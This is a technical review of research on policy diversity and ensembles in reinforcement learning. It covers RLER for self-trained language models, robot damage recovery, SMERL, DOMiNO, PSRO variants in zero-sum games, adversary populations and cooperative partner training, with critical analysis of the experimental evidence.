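A language model can train on mathematics problems without an answer key by sampling several solutions, treating the most common answer as correct, and rewarding the solutions that reach it. If the model is confidently wrong, its mistake can win the vote and become even more common. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, try to prevent this with RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), which pools several models' answers before assigning rewards. After training, RLER merges the models' weights into a single model.

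Pooling can correct a mistake only if the models don't all make it. In RLER, they start with the same weights but learn from different problems. Tan and colleagues measure the gain from diversity as

$$\Delta=\text{accuracy of the majority answer}-\text{mean accuracy of the members}.$$

In the main experiment, which used two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math, $\Delta$ was 0.5 percentage points at the start of training, rose to 4.9 points 40% of the way through, and fell to 2.1 points by the end.

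Tan and colleagues then varied the number of models while keeping the total at 16 sampled solutions per training problem. Accuracy in the table is the average over eight attempts at each problem in six mathematics tests.

| Models | Solutions per model | Gain from diversity | Accuracy | Solved within eight attempts | Memory compared with one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3.8 points | 37.5% | 52.8% | about 2× |
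| 4 | 4 | 4.5 points | 37.6% | 53.5% | about 4× |
| 8 | 2 | 5.1 points | 37.2% | 54.0% | about 8× |

The gain from diversity, $\Delta$, rose steadily with the number of models, but accuracy hardly changed. $\Delta$ is a difference, so it can rise because the majority answer gets better or the individual members get worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that with eight models, the noise from having only two solutions per model offsets the benefit of diversity. Accuracy was also measured on the merged model, which no longer votes, so better voting during training helps only if the merged model learns from it. The differences in accuracy are at most 0.4 points and have no error bars, so they don't show that eight models are worse than two.

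RLER as a whole did improve accuracy. The best competing method without an answer key reached 35.3%, and training with an answer key reached 38.9%. A single model trained with RLER's way of calculating rewards reached 36.0%, so part of RLER's advantage doesn't come from having several models. Two models, the number Tan and colleagues recommend, gave most of the benefit. With four models, doubling the sampled solutions to 32 raised accuracy only from 37.6% to 37.9%, and the gain from diversity stayed almost the same, at 4.6 points.

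## Does a diverse set of policies cope better when the environment changes?

A change that defeats one policy may spare another that does the task differently. Suppose each member of an ensemble has a 30% chance of still working after a change. If the members survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one of five still works is

$$1-(1-0.3)^5\approx0.83.$$

Five clones survive or fail together, so their chance is 0.3, the same as for a single policy.

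A member picked at random also has a 30% chance of working, however diverse the ensemble is. Diversity therefore helps only if the owner can find a member that still works, which usually takes trials. If the owner tries the members one at a time and keeps the first that works, both ensembles average 0.3 successes in a job that lasts one episode. Over five episodes, the diverse ensemble averages 3.1 successes and the clones 1.5. Over 100 episodes, they average 82 and 30. These figures assume that a failed trial wastes only that episode, and diversity gives no advantage if the first fall destroys the robot.

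The 0.83 also depends on members failing independently. When one of two corridors is blocked, exactly one of the always-left and always-right policies still works. But suppose half of all changes are so severe that no policy works, and the other half leave each member an independent 60% chance of working. Each member still works 30% of the time, but at least one of five works only 49% of the time.

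Training for diversity can also make the members weaker, but an owner who can select the best member after the change can tolerate much weaker members. If five members survive or fail independently, each needs only a 7% chance of surviving to match the clones' 30% chance that at least one survives. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experiment has to compare ensembles that perform equally well before the change and get the same number of trials after it.

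### A robot with a missing leg

The best-known demonstration used a real six-legged robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) first ran the MAP-Elites search in a simulator of the intact robot. Their behaviour descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg. The search filled about 13,000 of the resulting 15,625 cells with different gaits. It took 40 million simulated trials, or about two weeks on one multi-core computer.

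They then damaged the real robot and let it choose gaits from the archive without any information about the damage. The table compares the median speed of the gaits it found with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
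| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials, which took about a minute. Trying all 13,000 gaits would have taken far too long, so the robot used each trial to correct its predictions for similar gaits. Let $P(x)$ be the speed of gait $x$ in the simulator. After the robot tries gait $x_1$ and measures a speed $v$, its prediction for any other gait becomes approximately

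$$\mu(x)=P(x)+k(x,x_1)\,\big(v-P(x_1)\big),$$

where $k$ is 1 for the same gait and falls towards 0 as the descriptors move apart.

Suppose the simulator predicted 0.30 m/s for a gait and the damaged robot reached only 0.05 m/s. With Cully and colleagues' settings, $k$ is 0.75 for a gait that differs from the tested one by 0.25 in one leg's ground contact, so its predicted speed falls by 0.19 m/s. For a gait at distance 1, it falls by only 0.02 m/s. The robot next tries the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops once a tested gait reaches 90% of the best prediction. After the robot lost its middle left leg, many of the gaits that still worked well were the ones that used it least.

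The descriptor keeps different gaits in the archive and indicates which ones are likely to fail together. Feiden and colleagues suggest that the method succeeded because the descriptor matched the damage, since gaits that differ in how they use each leg help when a leg fails. But Cully and colleagues got similar results with a descriptor based on how the body tilts, and in simulation with six features drawn at random from 63.

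The comparison with the hand-designed gait doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because that gait is a single behaviour that wasn't adapted through trials. Cully and colleagues also tested a standard search method that adjusted the gait's 36 parameters directly. It found no working gait, but it lacked the results of the 40 million simulated trials used to build the archive, so the archive's advantage could come from prior knowledge as well as variety. A better control would have been an archive of fast but similar gaits, tested with the same search method and number of trials.

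The method also worked on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm was tested with 14 different faults, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, and usually recovered in fewer than ten trials.

Trials disrupt a robot's work less if it can continue its task while running them. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presents a method that allows this, again using behaviours generated in advance in a simulator of the intact robot. Without human help, the damaged robots recovered most of their ability to move among obstacles.

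### Which changes SMERL's theory covers

SMERL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, rewards each member for being distinguishable from the others, but only while its return is close to the best known. To find that best return, it first trains an ordinary agent with SAC, an algorithm that rewards randomness in the choice of actions as well as return.

The theory behind SMERL covers a changed environment if its best policy meets two conditions:

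1. In the training environment, this policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.
2. The policy produces the same trajectories in both environments.

A blocked corridor satisfies both conditions. The best policy now goes right, which was already a good policy before the change, and it still follows the same path. A heavier robot usually breaks the second condition, because the same motor commands now move it differently. Kumar and colleagues argue that small forces and brief motor failures fit the definition, but a force that alters the robot's movement also alters its trajectory, which strictly speaking breaks the second condition.

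Kumar and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best is itself the best policy in some environment of this set. Complete protection therefore requires an ensemble that contains all such policies. The theorem assumes the ensemble has enough members, but the number needed can be very large. A task with ten junctions, each with two equally good routes, would require 1,024 members, while their robot experiments trained five.

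### Five policies with one trial each

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots, with obstacles, forces and motor failures of increasing severity. After each change, they ran every member once, picked the one with the highest return, and ran it five more times. They trained with three random seeds.

SMERL did at least as well in every test as five SAC policies trained without the diversity reward, and often did better. Both methods had five trials, but SMERL's individual policies may have been better, since it beat SAC even when the change was very small. Some of its advantage may therefore not come from having alternatives when one policy fails. The five SAC policies also did better than a single SAC policy in eight of the nine combinations of robot and change, so part of the benefit came from having several policies to choose from.

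Always adding the diversity reward, even to members with poor returns, usually gave results similar to or worse than SMERL's. The main exception was the walking robot with failing motors. Under very large changes, every method failed on most tasks.

Kumar and colleagues also report the return for each of SMERL's five members when a force acted on a running robot. The returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

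| Force | Member that was best in training | Mean of the five | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −91 | −72 |
| 300 | −424 | −528 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −709 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −1,088 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,292 | −1,238 |

At a force of 500, the best member lost less than half as much as the member an owner would have chosen from the training results, even though the best member had the worst training return of the five, at −133. At 900, all the members did badly, and choosing among them hardly helped. The best of five noisy results is partly luck, so the gain from selection is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

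### DOMiNO and a control with ten similar policies

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) provides a better control. DOMiNO's first policy maximises only the task return, and the others must reach at least 90% of its return. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) points out that this rule assumes the first policy's return is positive.

The diversity reward pushes each policy away from its nearest neighbour. If $\psi^i$ is the average of the features $\phi$ under policy $i$, and $j$ is the policy with the closest average, the reward is

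$$r_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\big(\psi^i-\psi^j\big).$$

For example, if one policy lifts its left leg slightly higher on average than another, it gets more reward for lifting that leg. Ten policies trained to make a simulated walker stand upright learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, or with the legs spread.

Zahavy and colleagues then changed the walker's body or the physics in four ways, and in a fifth test switched off two joints at regular intervals. They ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes, picked the best, and measured its return over 40 further episodes so that lucky trial scores wouldn't inflate the result. They repeated the experiment with 20 training seeds.

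After small changes, the policy chosen from DOMiNO's set did about as well as a single policy trained only for the task. After large changes, it earned 1.5 to 2 times the single policy's return. A ratio can be high even when both returns are poor, so Zahavy and colleagues also report the returns themselves. Every method's return fell as the changes grew, but DOMiNO's fell more slowly.

In the control experiment, ten policies that maximised only the task return, with the same 100 trial episodes, did about as well as the single policy. So neither the number of policies nor the number of trials explains DOMiNO's gain. Initial quality doesn't explain it either. Quality was similar before the change, and any difference should have favoured the control, because DOMiNO's policies were allowed to give up 10% of their return. This comparison is the strongest evidence in these experiments that diversity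 itself helps.

The control may have been weak, though. DOMiNO's policies share one network, with the policy's number as an extra input. If the control policies also shared one network, little in their training would have made them differ, and ten separately trained networks might have adapted better.

DOMiNO still beat the single policy with fewer trials, about 30 episodes in total or three per policy. On another simulated walker, DOMiNO helped after changes to the legs and on ground with stumps or pits, but made no clear difference on stairs.

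Zahavy and colleagues also tested SMERL's rule with DOMiNO's diversity reward. They first chose a diversity weight of 0.5 because it gave the most diverse set with high returns in the unchanged environment. After the environment changed, a weight of 1 worked better, and with it SMERL did about as well as DOMiNO. The weight that gave the best combination of return and diversity score before the change therefore didn't produce the set that adapted best.

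### AutoQD under changed friction and mass

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested AutoQD on a two-legged walker whose friction or mass they changed after training. For each method, they measured the return of the best policy over a range of changes and calculated the area under the resulting curve. Aurora and LSTM-Aurora learn their descriptors by compressing the states that policies visit. The second and third columns describe the policies before the change, averaged over three runs.

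| Method | Best return | Vendi Score | Area, friction | Area, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 239 | 12.17 | 1,430 | 296 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 251 | 3.36 | 1,226 | 272 |
| Aurora | 254 | 2.88 | 1,309 | 261 |
| DvD | 196 | 1.06 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 191 | 5.54 | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-designed descriptors | 7 | 1.57 | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD had the most diverse policies and adapted best to both changes. Among the other methods, those with higher Vendi Scores did not reliably adapt better. SMERL had the second-highest score but adapted worse than every method except the search with hand-designed descriptors. DvD's ten policies behaved almost identically, yet they reached 84% of AutoQD's area when friction changed.

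The best return before the change correlates more strongly with the area than the Vendi Score does. Its rank correlation is 0.83 for friction and 0.77 for mass, compared with 0.49 and 0.54 for the Vendi Score. These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only six methods, but they do show why a test of diversity must compare methods of equal quality. The search with hand-designed descriptors never found a good walker, so its failure to adapt is weak evidence about its descriptors.

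The number of candidate policies also differed. AutoQD's archive had room for 10,000 policies, while DvD and SMERL had ten each. When trials are unlimited, as they were in this test, choosing the best of thousands of policies is a large advantage.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also counted how many policies still worked well after the change. They set two thresholds for success, 90% and 70% of the highest return any method had achieved before the change. At 90%, AutoQD had the most successful policies across the changes in friction and mass. At 70%, LSTM-Aurora had many successful policies when friction was up to three times its normal value, but AutoQD and DvD did better beyond that. Also at 70%, AutoQD generally came second to LSTM-Aurora when mass changed.

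These counts favour large archives, because 100 successes out of 5,000 count for more than 10 out of 10. The 90% threshold also excludes methods whose policies fell short of it even before the change. DvD's best return before the change averaged only 77% of Aurora's.

Most of AutoQD's policies did badly after the changes, and their mean return was generally lower than that of DvD's policies. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis argue that this is to be expected, because a diverse set should contain some members that adapt much better than others and doesn't need all of them to cope. This follows from the survival calculation, where weak members do no harm if the owner can identify a strong one.

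However, weak policies make it harder to find one that works. If ten policies out of 1,000 still work, finding one by trying them in random order takes about 91 trials on average, compared with about two if five out of ten still work. A large archive therefore needs either quick trials or a search like the six-legged robot's, which uses one failure to rule out similar gaits.

### Balancing a pole under stronger gravity

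Feiden and colleagues tested their signature-based descriptor on balancing a pole on a cart. They varied gravity from 0 to 100 (Earth's is 9.81) and the pole's length from 0 to 10 (normally 1), which gave 400 altered environments. They ran every policy ten times in each environment and kept the best policy's result.

The experiment compared two archives of policies against 48 ordinary policies, twelve from each of four training algorithms. One archive sorted policies by their path signatures, and the other by the final position of the cart and angle of the pole. The highest possible return is 500.

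| Set of policies | Number | QD Score | Mean of the best returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive by final position | 612 | 312,486 | 146.6 |
| Archive by signature | 127 | 122,101 | 255.5 |
| Ordinary training | 48 | not calculated | 253.6 |

The archive with the higher QD Score coped much worse. The two archives use different descriptors, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who relied on them would have chosen the wrong set. Having more policies didn't help either. Final position may have been such a poor descriptor here because carts can end up in many places while their policies react to a falling pole in much the same way.

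The 48 ordinary policies did as well as the signature archive, although their training didn't explicitly encourage diversity. The four algorithms may have produced useful variety on their own, or the individual policies may have been better. Feiden and colleagues didn't match the sets for quality or size, and they chose the best policy separately in each environment, with no limit on trials. The experiment therefore supports the signature as a better descriptor than final position, but it doesn't show that training for diversity beats ordinary training.

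### Unusual chess positions

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues applied the idea to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained a league of players in one network and rewarded them for playing differently. The rules of chess stay the same, but the starting position changes and may be unlike anything in the program's own games.

The league solved twice as many difficult puzzles as AlphaZero, where a puzzle counted as solved if any player in the league solved it. The puzzles included Penrose positions, which people can often judge easily but chess programs misjudge. The league had more attempts at each puzzle than a single player, but it also beat a more homogeneous team, which is better evidence that the differences between players mattered.

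In a real game, there is no way to check which player is right, so the researchers also tested a rule that chose a player for each opening. With this rule, the league was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%, compared with 50% between equal opponents. Different players were better in different openings, so the gain came from choosing among them, as it did with the damaged robots.

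### One random policy instead of several

A single policy that learns to act in varied ways might cope just as well, without having to choose between ensemble members. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximum-entropy training, which rewards random actions, provides some protection against changes in the environment.

For changes to the reward, the argument is short when there is only one decision. Training maximises the mean reward plus the entropy $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. For any other probabilities $q$, the sum $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log q(a)$ is at least $H(\pi)$, and the two are equal when $q=\pi$. Therefore

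$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)]+H(\pi)=\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(a)-\log q(a)\big].$$

A policy's mean reward plus its entropy equals the mean reward it would get in a worst case. In this case, an imaginary opponent changes the reward of each action from $r(a)$ to $r(a)-\log q(a)$, choosing the probability distribution $q$ that lowers the policy's mean reward the most. The policy with the highest mean reward plus entropy is therefore the best against this opponent. Subtracting the same constant from every changed reward doesn't affect which policy is best.

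In the two-corridor task, both directions earn a reward of 1. With a constant of 1.31, the opponent can block either corridor. For example, $q=(0.73,\,0.27)$ changes the rewards for left and right to 0 and 1. The coin-flip policy's mean reward is at least 0.38 whatever the opponent does, while always-left can fall to −0.31. When either corridor is blocked, the coin-flip policy averages 0.5.

An ensemble of always-left and always-right also gets 0.5 if its owner picks a member at random in every episode. A single policy that chooses left or right at random therefore protects against change as well as the ensemble does, unless the owner can learn from trials which member to use.

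Eysenbach and Levine also prove a lower bound on worst-case performance when the dynamics change, but it requires a modified reward and covers only a certain set of changes. Rewarding randomness doesn't guarantee that a policy learns several routes. In a navigation task by Kumar and colleagues, nearly all of SAC's paths went straight to the goal, while SMERL's six policies took distinct routes. SAC's reward for randomness was evidently too weak there to make detours worthwhile.

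Another alternative is to train one policy in many environments. If friction varies during training, for example, the policy may learn to handle new friction values at the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues object that someone has to specify the variations, and that the policy may fail when something else changes. Diversity methods have a similar limitation, because someone usually has to choose which features the members differ in.

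Kumar and colleagues tested a related method, RARL, which trains one policy against an adversary that disturbs it. RARL coped better with forces and motor failures than a single SAC policy did, but worse with obstacles. This suggests that such training helps most when the disturbances in training resemble the later change. None of the robot or pole-balancing experiments above compares an ensemble with a single policy trained across a deliberately chosen range of environments, so they can't show that diversity is the best way to prepare for change.

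### Resilience in teams

Bettini and colleagues trained two robots in wind. The robots kept their formation when the wind stopped, so they coped immediately when it returned. This result doesn't transfer directly to ensembles.

The robots benefited from their different roles by acting together, and they had already trained in the wind. Their results therefore show that a team can retain a useful division of roles, but not that one member selected from an ensemble can cope alone with a change that no member has met.

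## Does diversity protect against unfamiliar opponents and partners?

Unlike a blocked corridor, an opponent can look for an ensemble's weaknesses and exploit them. To make this harder, the ensemble's owner can draw a member at random before each game instead of trying members until one works. An opponent who can't predict the draw can't prepare specifically for that member. How much this protects the ensemble depends on which members it contains.

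### How much an opponent can win

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses. Suppose both players have the same options, and the ensemble's owner uses a mixture, which draws one member per game with fixed probabilities. The opponent knows the probabilities but not the draw. If $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average amount that policy $\pi$ wins against mixture $\sigma$, the population exploitability of the ensemble $\Pi$ is

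$$E(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi)}\;\max_{\pi}\;U(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $\Delta(\Pi)$ contains all mixtures of the members. The policy that wins the most against a mixture is the best response to it. Population exploitability is therefore the amount that a best-responding opponent wins when the owner uses the safest mixture available.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that loses to the other three, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

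| Ensemble | Safest mixture | Best response | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, losing move | Any | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | Rock, paper or scissors | 0 |

If the owner has only rock and paper and plays rock with probability $p$, the opponent wins $p$ on average by playing paper and $1-2p$ by playing scissors. The owner minimises the larger of these by choosing $p=1/3$, where both equal 1/3.

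A score based only on whether members choose different moves rates rock and the losing move as highly as rock and paper. For example, both pairs have a Vendi Score of 2. But an ensemble of rock and the losing move is no safer than rock alone.

Population exploitability measures only worst-case performance, not how well a population exploits weak opponents. An equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed this could win every game by playing paper.

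### Repeatedly adding a best response

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, build an ensemble for such games step by step:

1. Play the two sides' members against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Choose a mixture for each side from this table. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own mixture.
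3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that approximates the best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the ensemble and go back to step 1.

If PSRO starts with rock, it adds paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between those two moves is to play paper every time, so PSRO next adds scissors, the best response to paper. The equilibrium among all three moves is to play each with equal probability. PSRO produces this variety without a diversity score, and it never adds the losing move because that move isn't a best response to anything.

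In a large game, training each new policy takes a long time, so researchers want a small ensemble that is already hard to exploit. PSRO doesn't guarantee one. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for every rule that chooses the mixture using only payoffs between existing members, there is a game where PSRO either fails to reach an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every policy in the game.

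### Rewarding different behaviour or different payoffs

Many variants of PSRO reward the new policy for being different as well as for winning. *Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of difference, behavioural diversity and response diversity. Behavioural diversity is the distance between the occupancy measures that the new policy and the current mixture each produce when playing against the opponent's mixture.

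Response diversity compares payoffs. Let $a$ be the list of the new policy's payoffs against each of the opponent's members, and let the rows of $A$ be the same lists for the existing members. Then

$$D_{\text{response}}=\min_{\beta}\;\big\|A^{\top}\beta-a\big\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all mixtures of the existing members. This is zero if some mixture already gets the same payoffs as the new policy against every one of these opponents.

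Neither kind of diversity favours adding paper to rock over adding the losing move. Both moves differ from rock, and their payoffs are equally far from rock's. Against rock, paper, scissors and the losing move, in that order, rock's payoffs are $(0,-1,1,1)$, paper's are $(1,0,-1,1)$ and the losing move's are $(-1,-1,-1,0)$, so paper and the losing move are both at a squared distance of 6 from rock. Only the reward for winning, which Liu and colleagues keep in their objective, makes paper the better choice.

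Liu and colleagues tested both rewards in a game where each player picks a point on a plane with several humps, and no single point beats all others. They added the rewards to a version of PSRO that trains several responses in parallel. The table gives the exploitability of the equilibrium mixture the method chose and of the safest mixture the same ensemble could have formed. They estimated the second value using the strongest opponent they trained.

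| Diversity reward | Chosen mixture | Safest mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Behavioural only | 0.411 | 0.126 |
| Response only | 0.138 | 0.124 |
| Both | 0.133 | 0.122 |

Rewarding behavioural diversity alone made the chosen mixture three times as exploitable. The ensemble itself was hardly any worse, because its safest mixture was almost as safe as without the reward, but the method chose a poor mixture from it. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors when the ensemble contains only rock and paper. The equilibrium between them is to always play paper, which has an exploitability of 1, although a mixture of the two has an exploitability of only 1/3.

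Using both rewards gave the least exploitable ensemble, but reduced exploitability by less than 3%. In a simulated football game, policies trained with both rewards had the largest goal difference against the built-in opponents and won about 60% of matches against policies from the other methods. Liu and colleagues tuned the weights on the two rewards extensively, so someone with a new game may not get the same gain without more tuning.

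### When a wider range of payoffs misleads

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, object to rewarding new payoffs because a policy can get unusual payoffs by losing on purpose, as the losing move does. They also show that the reward can favour adding the wrong policy even when neither candidate is obviously bad.

In Yao and colleagues' example, both players hold policies A and B, and B beats A by 1. They can add C or D. Neither player has yet found a fifth policy, E, which beats A, B and D by 4 and loses to C by 4.

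| Policy added | Payoffs against A and B | Response diversity | Population exploitability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| D | 1 and 1 | above 0 | 4 |

A's payoffs against A and B are 0 and −1, and B's are 1 and 0. An equal mixture of A and B therefore gets 0.5 and −0.5, the same as C, so C adds no response diversity. Yet adding C lets the ensemble defend against E, while an ensemble of A, B and D always loses 4 to E. This is despite D looking like the better addition, since it beats both A and B and widens the range of payoffs.

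PSRO can still correct this mistake. After adding D, it would find E as the best response to D, and then C as the best response to E. The payoffs are misleading here because the table doesn't yet include E. In a game with thousands of possible strategies, however, training may end before PSRO finds the opponent that would correct the mistake.

### Why a larger set of mixtures is never less safe

Yao and colleagues instead consider the policy hull $H(\Pi)$, the set of all policies that mixtures of the members can represent. Population exploitability is a minimum over this set:

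$$E(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in H(\Pi)}\;\max_{\pi}\;U(\pi,\sigma).$$

If a second ensemble's hull contains everything in the first one's, its owner can still use the old safest mixture and may have a better one. So

$$H(\Pi)\subseteq H(\Pi')\quad\Rightarrow\quad E(\Pi')\le E(\Pi).$$

Exploitability is zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium strategy of the whole game. The range of payoffs does not determine whether exploitability is zero, because two different policies can have the same payoffs against the current opponents, as C and the mixture of A and B do.

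The inequality allows exploitability to stay the same when the hull grows. For example, adding the losing move to rock enlarges the hull but leaves exploitability at 1. Yao and colleagues state that their method reduces exploitability whenever it enlarges the hull, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) makes the same argument for behavioural diversity in general, but the reduction can be zero. If PSRO starts with the losing move and adds rock, which is a best response to it, exploitability is still 1.

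The theorem also applies only when one ensemble's hull contains the other's, so it doesn't justify preferring the more diverse of two ensembles with different members.

Yao and colleagues' method, PSD-PSRO (Policy Space Diversity PSRO), rewards a new policy for its distance from the hull:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{U(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in H(\Pi)}\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

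Here $\sigma$ is the opponent's mixture, and the states $s$ come from the new policy's own games against it. Finding the closest policy in the hull exactly takes a lot of computation, so PSD-PSRO samples some mixtures and uses the smallest distance among them. This can only overestimate the true distance, so a policy may get a reward for novelty even if an unsampled mixture already behaves the same way. Estimating the distance this way takes only about 8% of the running time in a small poker game.

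The distance compares actions, so in the button case a policy earns the reward for pressing green instead of red, even though this does not make the ensemble any safer.

### Results in poker and Goofspiel

In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, exploitability was 0.590 without the diversity reward and 0.356 with a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 5 it was 0.664, worse than with no reward. In a game with seven humps on a plane, exploitability fell from 0.409 to 0.017 at a weight of 2 and rose to 0.082 at a weight of 50. A moderate diversity reward helped a great deal in both games, but the right weight depends on the game, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

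They also tested the methods on Goofspiel, in which both players secretly bid cards for a series of prizes. With eight cards per player, the game was too large for them to calculate exploitability after each round of training, so they played the final agents against one another instead. PSD-PSRO won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, and 63% and 64% against two other variants. This is evidence that PSD-PSRO is strong against those agents, but a new opponent might still find a weakness.

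Zhang and colleagues independently tested PSRO and PSD-PSRO on Goofspiel with 13 cards. They combined each with four rules for choosing the mixture and gave every method the same number of game steps. Two of the rules, PRD and AlphaRank, are based on models of evolution. The table gives estimated population exploitability halfway through training and at the end, averaged over four runs.

| Rule for the mixture | PSRO, halfway | PSD-PSRO, halfway | PSRO, end | PSD-PSRO, end |
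|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| PRD | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Halfway through the runs, the diversity reward hadn't helped with any of the four rules and had clearly made results worse with three. By the end, it had helped with equal weights and PRD. With the Nash equilibrium, the rule that Yao and colleagues use, PSD-PSRO was still slightly behind, but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. One likely reason for the slow start is that each policy trains for a fixed number of steps, so training it to be different leaves less time for it to learn to win.

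Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, trains responses to many mixtures and estimates the population exploitability that the ensemble would have after adding each response. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate rather than choosing by a diversity score. It also adds the opponent policy it trained to make that estimate. Its final exploitability on the same game was 0.046, less than a third of the best PSD-PSRO result.

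The candidates' variety alone doesn't explain this. On four smaller games, performance dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues generated the same candidates but picked one at random. Adding a diversity reward while generating candidates helped most in Leduc poker and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere. So a varied set of candidates is useful mainly when the choice among them is based on something other than variety.

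### One agent against many adversaries

An ensemble can also serve as training opponents for a separate agent. RARL, which Kumar and colleagues compared with SMERL, uses only one adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains why one adversary may not be enough.

Their example is a robot that walks east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. Suppose the robot must lean with a constant force. Against an adversary that always blows from the north with a force of 1, it learns to lean north with a force of 1 and feels no net push. The net force on it then becomes 1 if the wind stops and 2 if the wind reverses. A robot that trains against both winds, and can't tell in advance which one is coming, does best in the worst case by not leaning, because the net force then never exceeds 1.

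Making a single adversary more random doesn't solve the problem if it draws a new force from a normal distribution at every step, because the pushes tend to cancel out. The robot therefore never experiences a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side. A coin-flip policy differs in the same way from an ensemble that commits to one member for a whole episode.

Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), draws one of $n$ adversaries for each episode. The adversary adds its own motor commands to the agent's, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, and receives the negative of the agent's reward:

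$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\bar\pi_1,\dots,\bar\pi_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r\big(s_t,\;a_t+\alpha\,\bar a^{\,i}_t\big)\Big].$$

In tests on three simulated robots, agents trained with one adversary didn't become consistently more robust to changes in physical dynamics, and new adversaries could exploit them. Agents trained with several adversaries were more robust to both. They were about as robust as agents trained with randomly varied mass and friction.

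RAP doesn't reward adversaries for being different from one another. They differ because they start from different random weights and learn from different episodes. If the agent learns to resist one attack, another adversary can get more reward by attacking differently, but Vinitsky and colleagues expect all the adversaries to become alike if the agent has only one weakness. Their comparison shows that having several adversaries helps, but it doesn't test whether a set with a higher diversity score would protect the agent better.

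### Cooking with a stranger

In cooperative tasks, two agents that always practise together can settle on habits that work well between them but fail with other partners. Training a whole group together doesn't necessarily help, because agents that share a reward benefit from adopting the same habits.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training the practice partners separately. It uses a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. Its method, fictitious co-play (FCP), first trains 32 agents, each with a copy of itself, and saves each one at three points: before training, halfway to its final reward, and at the end. It then trains a new agent with all 96 saved partners. These no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

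The table gives the average number of soups per episode with partners the agent hadn't trained with. The "imitated human" is a network trained to copy recorded human play.

| Practice partners | With imitated human | With skilled agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| FCP with varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
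| Fully trained partners only, varied designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Including earlier versions of the partners more than doubled the number of soups with the imitated human. Part of this gain could come from having 96 partners instead of 32. Varying the network designs gives a cleaner comparison because the number of partners stays at 32. It raised the result from 4.7 to 7.0 when all partners were fully trained, but made no improvement when FCP already included earlier versions. The last column is a weaker test of unfamiliar partners, since FCP's practice partners also include untrained agents.

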